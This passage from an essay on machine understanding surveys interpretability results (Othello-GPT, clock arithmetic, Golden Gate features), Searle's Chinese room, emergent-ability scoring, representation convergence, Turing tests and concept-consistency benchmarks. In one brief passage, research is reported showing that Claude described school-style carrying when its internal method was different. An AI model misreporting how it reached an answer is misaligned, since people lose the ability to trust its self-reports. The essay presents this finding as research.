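This is compatible with the probe reading 99.6 percent of squares correctly, because the two tests measure different things. The probe shows that information about the whole board is present, and the interventions show that the network uses it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new, and found that they mostly don't. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) reaches about the right conclusion. It accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board with a demonstrated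 role in prediction, but denies that calling this a "world model" justifies any wider claim about understanding.

The orbit result may be largely due to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave the network a separate symbol for each, so it started with no information about which intervals were adjacent. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to choices of this kind and corrects them. The corrected network learned a model like Kepler's, which describes the shape of the whole orbit, when it could use a long stretch of past positions, and one like Newton's, based on forces, when it could use only a short stretch.

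Training on sequences can therefore produce Newton's law, though it took people who knew what they were looking for to set up the training. The result about Kepler also matters, because Kepler predicted orbits without a law of gravity and nobody concludes that he didn't know what "planet" meant. A model's failure to use Newton's law is good evidence that it lacks a deep grasp of physics, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't grasp the meaning of words.

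### Piecemeal arithmetic

Language models add in the kind of strange way that Levesque allowed for. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates that the answer is about 92. Other parts work out how it must end, including that the last digit is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

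Researchers have found such collections of rough rules, or heuristics, in several models. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, one on arithmetic and one on Othello, that both describe their findings as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single coherent method. In Othello-GPT, some units respond only when a player takes a certain square while certain neighbouring squares are occupied, and others track how late in the game it is.

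By Levesque's standard, Claude's method is a kind of addition, because it takes the numbers apart and combines partial results. Whether the model understands what it is doing is less clear. A person who had learned a hundred rules of thumb for sums might add well and still not know how to solve a problem that the rules didn't cover. Krakauer and colleagues, who think that intelligence means doing more with less, quote Anthropic's remark about the "massive complexity underlying the model's responses" even in simple cases. That complexity counts against the idea that these models do more with less, although brains are complex too.

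Networks can also find a compact method. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that Nanda and others trained to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because the total, 126, goes once round the clock. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network did this for five speeds of rotation and added up the results, so that only the correct answer scored highly at all of them. Turning through two angles goes round the clock automatically, so the network never has to divide by 113 and take the remainder. It correctly answered sums it had not seen in training, and by disabling the rest of the network, the researchers could measure how well this method worked alone. However, small networks that only do clock arithmetic are very different from language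 models, and the methods researchers have found in larger models are usually messier.

### Beckmann and Queloz's three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections, and they make no claim about consciousness. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before and needing its own evidence.

One account defines conceptual understanding as connecting the many ways in which one thing can appear. Its example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. On this account, the feature must first be sensitive to the bridge in its different forms, and it responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages and to pictures. It must also be specific, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge, not for bridges or landmarks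 in general. Finally, it must affect what the model does. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

That last experiment is crude because it set the feature to ten times its maximum, a level that never occurs in ordinary use. The result shows that the feature can push the model towards the bridge, but it shows little about what the feature normally does. Changing one disc in Othello, or one state in the sentence about Dallas, is a better test because researchers can predict the particular new answer it should produce.

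Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts, such as the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of facts that change. For stored facts, the evidence comes from interventions that locate where a model adds information about a subject. For changing facts, Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT. They want evidence that the model's internal representation of the board is accurate and orderly, and that altering it changes the model's moves. They admit that the real world is more open-ended and noisy than an Othello board.

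Principled understanding means having one rule that covers many facts, as the clock-arithmetic network does. To show that a network has it, researchers have to find the part that carries out the rule, show that it works on new cases and show that performance depends on it. A general mechanism doesn't qualify if it doesn't explain any facts. For example, many language models have a mechanism that works for any word by finding an earlier occurrence of it and copying whatever came next, so a second "Michael" leads to "Jordan" if the first one did.

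A model can have all three kinds and still use a shortcut to answer a particular question. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side with little central control. In logical puzzles, for example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions". People make this mistake too, though they can often notice and correct it.

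In another experiment, researchers removed the parameters that matter only for a few particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. Memorised answers and general methods therefore seem to be partly separate inside a model, and in principle researchers could find out which produced a given reply.

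This approach is more useful than asking whether language models understand, yes or no. But Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion relies on defining understanding as the grasp of connections, which Searle would dispute. If that definition is right and certain mechanisms make the connections, then finding those mechanisms is finding understanding.

### Is it all more syntax?

Searle would probably answer that these inner states are just more symbols. The man in the room could do all of Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand without being able to tell that some of the numbers stood for a disc. The researchers know what the numbers stand for because they trained their probes on labelled boards. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that the network does learn a hidden model of the game, and includes the convention that links each symbol to a square among its "bridge principles".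 Searle would say that people supply that link.

Searle could say the same about the robot. Jin and Rinard define a program's meaning as the series of states it produces, and in their experiment each state is an arrangement of symbols on a grid. Their control shows that the model's activations fit one set of meanings better than another, which answers the charge that any interpretation would fit equally well. But on Searle's view, they have only connected symbols with other symbols.

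Many of his opponents are functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief or a thought because of what causes it and what it causes. A functionalist can agree that the man learns nothing about Othello, since only the calculation represents the board. But the functionalist can point out that the word "syntax" fits the rules for multiplying and adding, which refer only to numbers, better than it fits a state that follows the position of a disc, changes when a move captures the disc, and leads to the wrong moves when someone tampers with it.

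Brains present the same problem. Garg notes that neuroscientists use similar decoding methods to find out what patterns of brain activity represent. If Searle accepts that a pattern of firing can represent a disc, he has to say what that pattern has that the network's state lacks. His answer is the brain's causal powers, but he doesn't explain what these are or how they produce meaning.

A better reply for Searle is that the functionalist's test is too easy to pass. An ordinary Othello program from the 1980s stores the board in 64 memory cells. Anyone can read the board from those cells, and changing one of them changes the program's moves. SAM would pass too. It stored what John had ordered in a slot, and if someone had replaced the lobster there with a hamburger, SAM's answer would have been that John ate a hamburger. If a representation that the system uses is enough for understanding,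 then small programs have understood things for half a century, and understanding does not require scale.

Some functionalists would accept this and say that SAM understood a very little, much as Dennett thinks a thermostat differs from a person only in degree. Others would require more than one working representation. SAM could do almost nothing with "lobster" except put it in a slot and print it again. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to a nickname, a photograph and a sentence in another language, and it connects with features for San Francisco and the year the bridge opened. A system needs a great many parts to hold millions of connected features like that, so size matters for understanding under this version of functionalism.

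## Experiments that vary the size and training of models

If understanding takes millions of connected features, a large language model should have something that a small one of the same design lacks. Researchers have looked for it by training similar networks of many sizes, first comparing their test scores and later examining what changes inside them.

### The report of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They plotted test scores for five families of models against training compute, the total arithmetic used in training. On eight kinds of test, scores stayed near the level of random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rose well above it.

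One of the eight, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word, such as "bank", has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its makers suspected that its design or training objective was the reason. PaLM, a later model of the same general design, beat guessing, but only at 540 billion parameters.

The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters, about a ninth as many. A steady improvement between those two sizes would look just as sudden on the graph as a threshold for grasping what words mean.

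Krakauer and colleagues cite figures showing that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose sharply with model size. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten word-pieces long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

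| Chance that each word-piece is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily down the first column, but its score jumps from 11 to 60 percent. At p = 0.5 it would get a whole answer right about once in a thousand tries, so on a test of a hundred questions it would usually score zero and seem to have no ability. Treating mistakes as independent is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one mistake often leads to another.

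The same reasoning makes the jump in the addition scores look much less sudden. If we treat each sum as three digits that must all be right, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, which gives 22, 43 and 93 percent. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points for each doubling in size from 6 to 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points for each doubling from 13 to 175 billion, so the model was improving slightly faster before its apparent breakthrough than during it.

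Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and related models. When they counted how many word-pieces of each answer were wrong, performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, so on a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored another family of models, LaMDA, by the squared error in its probabilities, the jumps disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either multiple-choice grading or grading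 that required the whole answer to match exactly.

They could not rescore PaLM's answers on Word in Context, because those were not public. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six tasks, they found that models were already giving the right answer a higher probability at sizes where their scores had not improved. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since it doesn't account for why the quality of a model's intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance.

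### Luck in training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in internal representations during a single training run. Continuous scores still make many results easier to forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment in which continuous scores made results on five common tests more than 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the target compute.

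Some of the remaining jumps come from chance. A network starts training with random parameters, and most studies train only one network of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one network of each size would probably see a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck.

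In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it suddenly gains an ability. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose makers saved copies throughout training, and compared five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size. One task was to continue a string of digits that had already appeared once. In each model that learned the task, the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. This happened at different times in different models, but sooner on average in larger ones. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some of the smaller ones never did.

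The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each word-piece draws on the earlier ones. Attention is divided among many units called heads. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous digit and others to the digit that had to be copied. When Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and put them into the version of the model saved just before it, the earlier version could do most of what the later one could.

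This is good evidence that a mechanism can appear abruptly, and the scoring method can't explain the abruptness. But a model can repeat a string of digits without understanding what they stand for. Another task, working out which of two named people received something, is closer to following a story, though a model can do it by finding the name that has not been repeated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

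### A transition from position to content

*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical paper whose title suggests that it supports the case for thresholds. It analyses a network simple enough to describe with equations. The network has a single attention layer and takes sentences of two tokens, the units that stand in for words, as input. Each token is a list of d random numbers. The network adds a fixed list of numbers to each token to mark whether it came first or second.

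The network has to imitate a "teacher" that mixes the two tokens in proportions given by

attention = (1 − ω) × (pattern based on content) + ω × (pattern based on position)

The content pattern depends on the numbers in the tokens. The position pattern is always the same, giving each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. The constant ω, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two patterns.

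The network learns one list of d weights, Q, from n examples. To decide how much token i should attend to token j, it calculates

score = (1/d) × [(xᵢ + pᵢ) · Q] × [(xⱼ + pⱼ) · Q]

where x is a token's own list, p is the list for its position, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If Q lines up with the position lists, the score depends largely on where the tokens stand. If Q ignores the position lists and lines up with the teacher's content weights, the score depends on which tokens they are. Cui and colleagues call the first choice of Q the positional solution and the second the semantic solution.

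Which of them fits the examples better depends on the ratio

α = n / d

the number of examples for each number in a token. Below a critical value of α, the positional solution has the lower error, and above it the semantic one does. With very long lists and correspondingly many examples, the best solution switches abruptly from one to the other, which makes this a phase transition in the strict sense. Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed well with the equations. The critical value rises with ω, since the network needs more examples to detect a pattern in the content when position accounts for more of what the teacher does.

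Cui and colleagues also compared the attention network with a simpler one that could use only position. The attention network did worse than the simpler one while it relied on position, and did better only after it switched to using content and had enough examples.

These equations describe which solution is best, not which one training will find. To reach the semantic solution reliably, the researchers started the network at the teacher's weights, which an ordinary learner would not know. When it started from random weights, the network sometimes reached one solution, sometimes the other, and sometimes got stuck elsewhere.

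"Semantic" here means only that a mechanism uses which token appears rather than where it appears. The tokens are random numbers that refer to nothing. Searle would call both mechanisms syntax. The man in the Chinese room could follow an instruction to copy the third character in a row (position) or to find the character shaped like a box with a line through it (content) without learning any Chinese.

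The transition comes from having more data for a network of a given size, not from making the network bigger. Enlarging the network without adding examples can push it back below the threshold, because α halves when d doubles.

### Features shared across languages

In 2025, Anthropic reported a comparison of how models handle meaning across languages. Its researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, including English, French and Chinese. Much the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These triggered a feature for largeness, which other parts of the model turned into a word in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

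The English "small", the French "petit" and the Chinese 小 are written differently, so a feature that responds to all three is not responding to the written form of a word. The larger model shared more features across languages than the smaller one, although the smaller model has less room for separate copies of each idea and so might have been expected to share more. This supports the view that larger models organise words more by meaning.

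However, it compares only two models, too few to tell a gradual increase from a sudden one. The larger model may also have been trained on more text in each language, or on more translations, and either could increase sharing even if the models were the same size. Anthropic made a similar comparison in 2024, describing the features in a toy language model as rather superficial and those in Claude 3 Sonnet as deep and abstract, but these two models differed in much more than size.

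Searle could still dismiss a shared feature as one more symbol, as he could Othello-GPT's internal board.

### Do larger models come to represent the same world?

Jha and colleagues translated between networks' embeddings but left open whether larger networks resemble one another more. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, even when one network has learned only from text and another only from pictures. They think both networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall.

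One study compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, it listed the ten pictures the vision model treated as most similar to the picture, and the ten captions the language model treated as most similar to the caption. The alignment score is the average share of the listed pictures whose own captions were also listed. Scores rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted text. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled one another more closely.

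Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work for a great many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every picture and every sentence records an event completely. Some networks learn to place two things close together according to

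similarity = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If pictures and sentences both record the same events without loss, these probabilities are the same for both, so both kinds of network arrive at the same similarities. Colours provide a real example. The arrangement of colours that a network learns from how colour words occur together in text is roughly the one it learns from how colours occur together in pictures, and both resemble the way people see colours.

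Huh and colleagues write that, if the hypothesis is right, a network trained on text alone would achieve "some notion of grounding" in the visual world. That would answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument, though the answer would depend on scale. But Huh and colleagues also point out that no sentence fully conveys a solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The highest score they found between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the two models still disagreed on more than eight neighbours out of ten.

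Later tests have narrowed the claim:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is nothing to find. Longer lists of numbers match more by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the captions and seeing how much similarity remained. On one measure of overall arrangement, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85.
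- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set of pictures and captions from 1,024 to about a million. The ten nearest neighbours are then much closer, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. The tendency for better language models to align more with vision became much weaker.
- *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the tendency persists in newer language models when the captions are informative enough. But a vision model and a language model still resemble each other far less than two models of the same kind do.

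Larger models therefore seem to agree more with one another about which things are alike, at a fairly coarse level. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the distinctions on which vision and language models agree also match people's judgements.

Language models can have similar activations without reasoning well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems. Their activations were similar while they took in a problem (a similarity score of 0.875 out of 1) but not while they produced an answer (0.274). In science and general knowledge, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most got right. In mathematics, they were more alike on problems that most got right, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

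Untrained networks were even more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity can't come from shared knowledge of it. Usama and Chang also used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the high scores may partly come from chance matches. That makes them even weaker evidence that the networks share a grasp of reality.

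*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that similarity can't settle what a representation is about. Two networks could match perfectly, each with a state that responds both to horses and to cows seen in the dark, and that state could still mean either "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow in the dark", with none. Putnam's shuffle leads to the same conclusion, since it changes what the states refer to without changing how near they are to each other. Convergence could still interest someone who thinks that causes fix meaning. Cameras connect a vision model to lobsters more directly than text does, and a language model whose states are arranged in the same way may be responding to the same causes.

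### Changing one thing at a time

Few of these comparisons change size alone. Wei and colleagues warn that models trained with more compute usually have more parameters too, and that the point where an ability appears isn't fixed. In their examples, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with only 70 billion, both did well above chance on a broad examination covering subjects such as history and law. Training each took about the same amount of compute, because Chinchilla trained on far more text.

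Newer models vary even more. On Usama and Chang's 800 problems, a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters got 64.8 percent right and an earlier Gemma with 2 billion got 24.5 percent. A Qwen model with 14 billion got 51 percent, so the largest of the three did not score highest.

Small networks allow cleaner experiments because researchers can train hundreds of them and change only one thing. Zhao and colleagues found that networks with a single layer never learned to add numbers longer than those in training, however wide that layer was, but deeper networks could. This skill therefore required some minimum capacity, and extra parameters helped only when they added layers.

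They also trained networks to turn statements into questions. For "The man who can cook will leave", the correct rule moves "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb and gives "Can the man who cook will leave?" The example questions in training fitted both rules. Networks with three layers usually followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers always followed the correct rule, and some always followed the crude one, though they differed only in chance features of their training. Having more layers made a network more likely to learn a consistent rule, but didn't determine which rule it learned.

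Experiments like these can show that a skill needs a model of a certain size, or that more data makes the skill more likely, but not that the skill amounts to understanding. Even a large jump in scores on a test of knowledge may not reflect any knowledge. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, replaced its final layers with random ones, and trained 80 copies on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from the broad examination. Each question had four options, so guessing would give a score of about 25 percent. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. When they made up 10 percent, some copies still scored close to zero while others reached 25 percent or more. When they made up more than 20 percent, all 80 scored about 25 percent or higher. Copies that moved from zero to 25 percent had learned to reply with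 one of the letters A to D.

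## What behaviour can show, and how specialists judge it

The small Qwen models raised their scores by learning to reply with a letter from A to D, without learning any history or law, so good behaviour on a test can have a trivial cause. Yet we also rely mostly on behaviour when we judge that another person has understood us, and the oldest argument for machine understanding starts from that fact.

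### Turing's test and other minds

In the game that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that the judge isn't swayed by what the machine is made of. If the judge can't tell, Turing thought, we have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (Masley, 2026) quotes Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but people who say this today still expect to be contradicted.

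Searle's critics used the same idea in what he called the other minds reply. They argued that we can tell that other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so if a computer performs as well as they do, we should credit it with understanding too.

Searle replied that the issue was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that he couldn't be attributing just a program and its output, because those can exist without the mental state.

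This is a good answer to anyone who defines understanding as a kind of behaviour, but a weaker one to someone who treats behaviour as evidence of understanding. A doctor who finds a fever has a reason to suspect an infection, even though the fever is not the infection itself. The dispute is also about whether the right program can run without any understanding.

Searle agreed that it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we found out that a program was controlling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what he would say about aliens who could converse as we do but had a different biology. It also raises a puzzle about evolution. If a creature without conscious understanding could behave exactly like one with it, then predators and mates could not tell them apart, and natural selection could not favour conscious understanding.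 Searle could reply that selection keeps whatever mechanism produces the behaviour, and that in animals this happened to be a brain that understands.

We have evidence besides behaviour that other people understand, because their brains are like ours and each of us knows from experience that such a brain can understand. Nobody has that evidence about a language model. A model's conversation is also weaker evidence than an alien's would be, because the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing and would tend to sound as if it understood whether or not it did.

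The Churchlands also deny that passing Turing's test is enough, but for a different reason. They think it matters how a system produces its answers, as Block's machine with its stored conversations suggests, and that the rule-following room produces them in the wrong way. Good behaviour from a system organised like a brain could persuade them, but no behaviour from a programmed computer would persuade Searle that the program was responsible for any understanding.

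### A definition that someone can test

Herbert Simon and Eisenstadt replied to Searle in *A Chinese Room that Understands* (2002), which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises. They distinguished two versions of strong AI. "Logical" strong AI holds that any program able to pass the Turing test must understand, and they accepted that Searle had refuted it. "Empirical" strong AI holds that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. They argued that nobody can settle the second claim without a definition of "understand" that provides a test.

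Simon and Eisenstadt took their own definition of understanding from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is what determines that set. To understand "lobster" is to have and use an intension that picks out lobsters. Simon and Eisenstadt described three programs that they credited with mental abilities, including understanding. They said that computers learn intensions by associating words with what their sensors detect, and they called the evidence for empirical strong AI overwhelming. They thought understanding was easier to establish in a machine than in a person, since anyone can inspect the program.

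Their demand is fair. Without a definition of understanding, sceptics can dismiss any result and enthusiasts can claim any result as proof. But most of the argument then becomes about which definition to use. Searle would call a link between "lobster" and a camera's output more syntax. A model trained only on text would also have trouble meeting a definition that relies on sensors. Inspection has also become harder since 2002. Researchers can print every parameter of a language model and still need years of work to find out what a few of its features do.

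### Five minutes with a stranger

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had judges talk to one partner at a time. The judges thought GPT-4 was human 54 percent of the time and real humans were human 67 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a harder version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then had to decide which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from the online platform Prolific, and analysed 1,023 games.

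The researchers told some of the models to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, usually wrote fewer than five words and knew little about the world. For comparison, they included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s.

| Machine | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the 19-year-old | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1, playing the 19-year-old | 56% |
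| LLaMA-3.1, told only to seem human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 21% |

Judges could tell people from ELIZA, so they weren't simply guessing. When GPT-4.5 played a teenager, they picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

GPT-4.5 did about twice as well with the longer instructions, although its parameters were the same both times. Whatever it understood about English cannot have doubled, so the difference came from style. The judges' accounts support this. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. One of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought no AI would be so rude. The researchers also delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds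 per character to imitate typing.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, not intelligence directly. They add that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because to win, the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. This argument isn't quite convincing. If judges mostly go by style, a machine that uses the right slang can seem more human than a person who punctuates carefully.

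What a chatbot says about itself is also weak evidence, because a few lines of instructions can change it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example from 2024, ChatGPT first said that it understood English words, then said that it lacked true understanding when the questions turned to Searle. The Encyclopedia remarks that a system that argues this way won't pass the Turing test.

### A proof that nobody could copy

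Mathematics is a better test because the judge need not be a person, and it is also where AI's results have changed fastest. In September 2025, Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that by June 2026 the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. In November 2026, Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s.

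The problem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with n rows, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent both have n! terms, which is about 2.4×10¹⁸ when n is 20. The determinant has a shortcut that takes roughly n³ steps, or 8,000 for the same table. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent or been able to prove that there wasn't one. The new proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, polynomially many additions and multiplications are never enough to compute the permanent. Aaronson noted in 2011 that mathematicians had found this general kind of statement very hard to prove.

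These proofs rule out two simple explanations of good behaviour. The models can't have remembered the answer, because nobody had written one, though they could draw on decades of published techniques. A generous reader can't have filled in the gaps either, because both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Masley observes that many people who deny that AI can think infer that it will never discover anything new. The proofs refute that prediction, but Searle didn't make it, so they don't weaken his argument.

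Using Lean's check against Searle is awkward because Lean accepts or rejects a step by its form alone. A man who had never heard of a matrix could do the same checking by hand and still know nothing about matrices when he finished. Lean also can't check whether the formal statement at the top of the file says what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. Someone who knows what they mean has to confirm that.

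But finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and if a graduate student had found this one, no examiner would doubt that she understood permanents. The proofs are strong evidence of understanding as the conceptual role view describes it, but much weaker evidence that the program understands the word "lobster".

### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

If a student can prove a hard theorem about permanents, we can trust them to compute a small permanent. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this kind of inference from one success to others may fail for language models. They call the resulting illusion Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades built to look like real villages.

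They start with why exams work for people. Treat a person's grasp of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 for every example the person would accept and 0 for every other. Let f* be the correct function and H the set of functions that people actually have, right or wrong. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in H,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

Any person who answers the keystone questions correctly has the concept right. A short exam can establish this because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. But this guarantee holds only for functions in H. If a language model's function can fall outside H, the model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

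The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the tasks that involved producing an example, and the same share of those that involved editing one. They misclassified about 27 percent of examples. The published figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

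In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini did so less than 2 percent of the time, which suggests that this kind of incoherence isn't inherent to language models. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in a test where models had to write new questions on a topic, answer them and grade the answers. In a typical failure on that test, Claude correctly worked out that you and I are third cousins if your father's grandfather and my mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejected that answer.

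How damaging these results are depends on how people would do on the same tasks. Teachers often meet students who can recite the definition of a concept but can't apply it, and Mancoridis and colleagues concede that they wouldn't trust a student who had only recited the quadratic formula. They also made the entry test harder by adding classification questions, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions, which is more worrying. They answer the objection that people might fail the tasks too by giving examples of errors they think no one who understood the concept would make. Scores from people would have been more persuasive. The results are also limited to models from 2025 or earlier.

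### Easy questions, asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a good measure of how crude the best newer systems still are. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for consistency only if it keeps answering correctly across repeated tries and variants.

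Of 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try and solved every question family at least once, but they averaged 86 percent on consistency. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes the top consistency score, 92 percent, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap was much larger for other models, one of which solved almost every family at least once but only about 19 percent of them consistently.

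The fall from about 97 percent to 86 looks worse than it is, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scoring made progress in arithmetic look sudden. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and slips at random will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time, and sixteen in a row only 61 percent. So random slips alone would produce a drop of about this size or larger. People who understand a question also slip, though probably less often on questions this easy.

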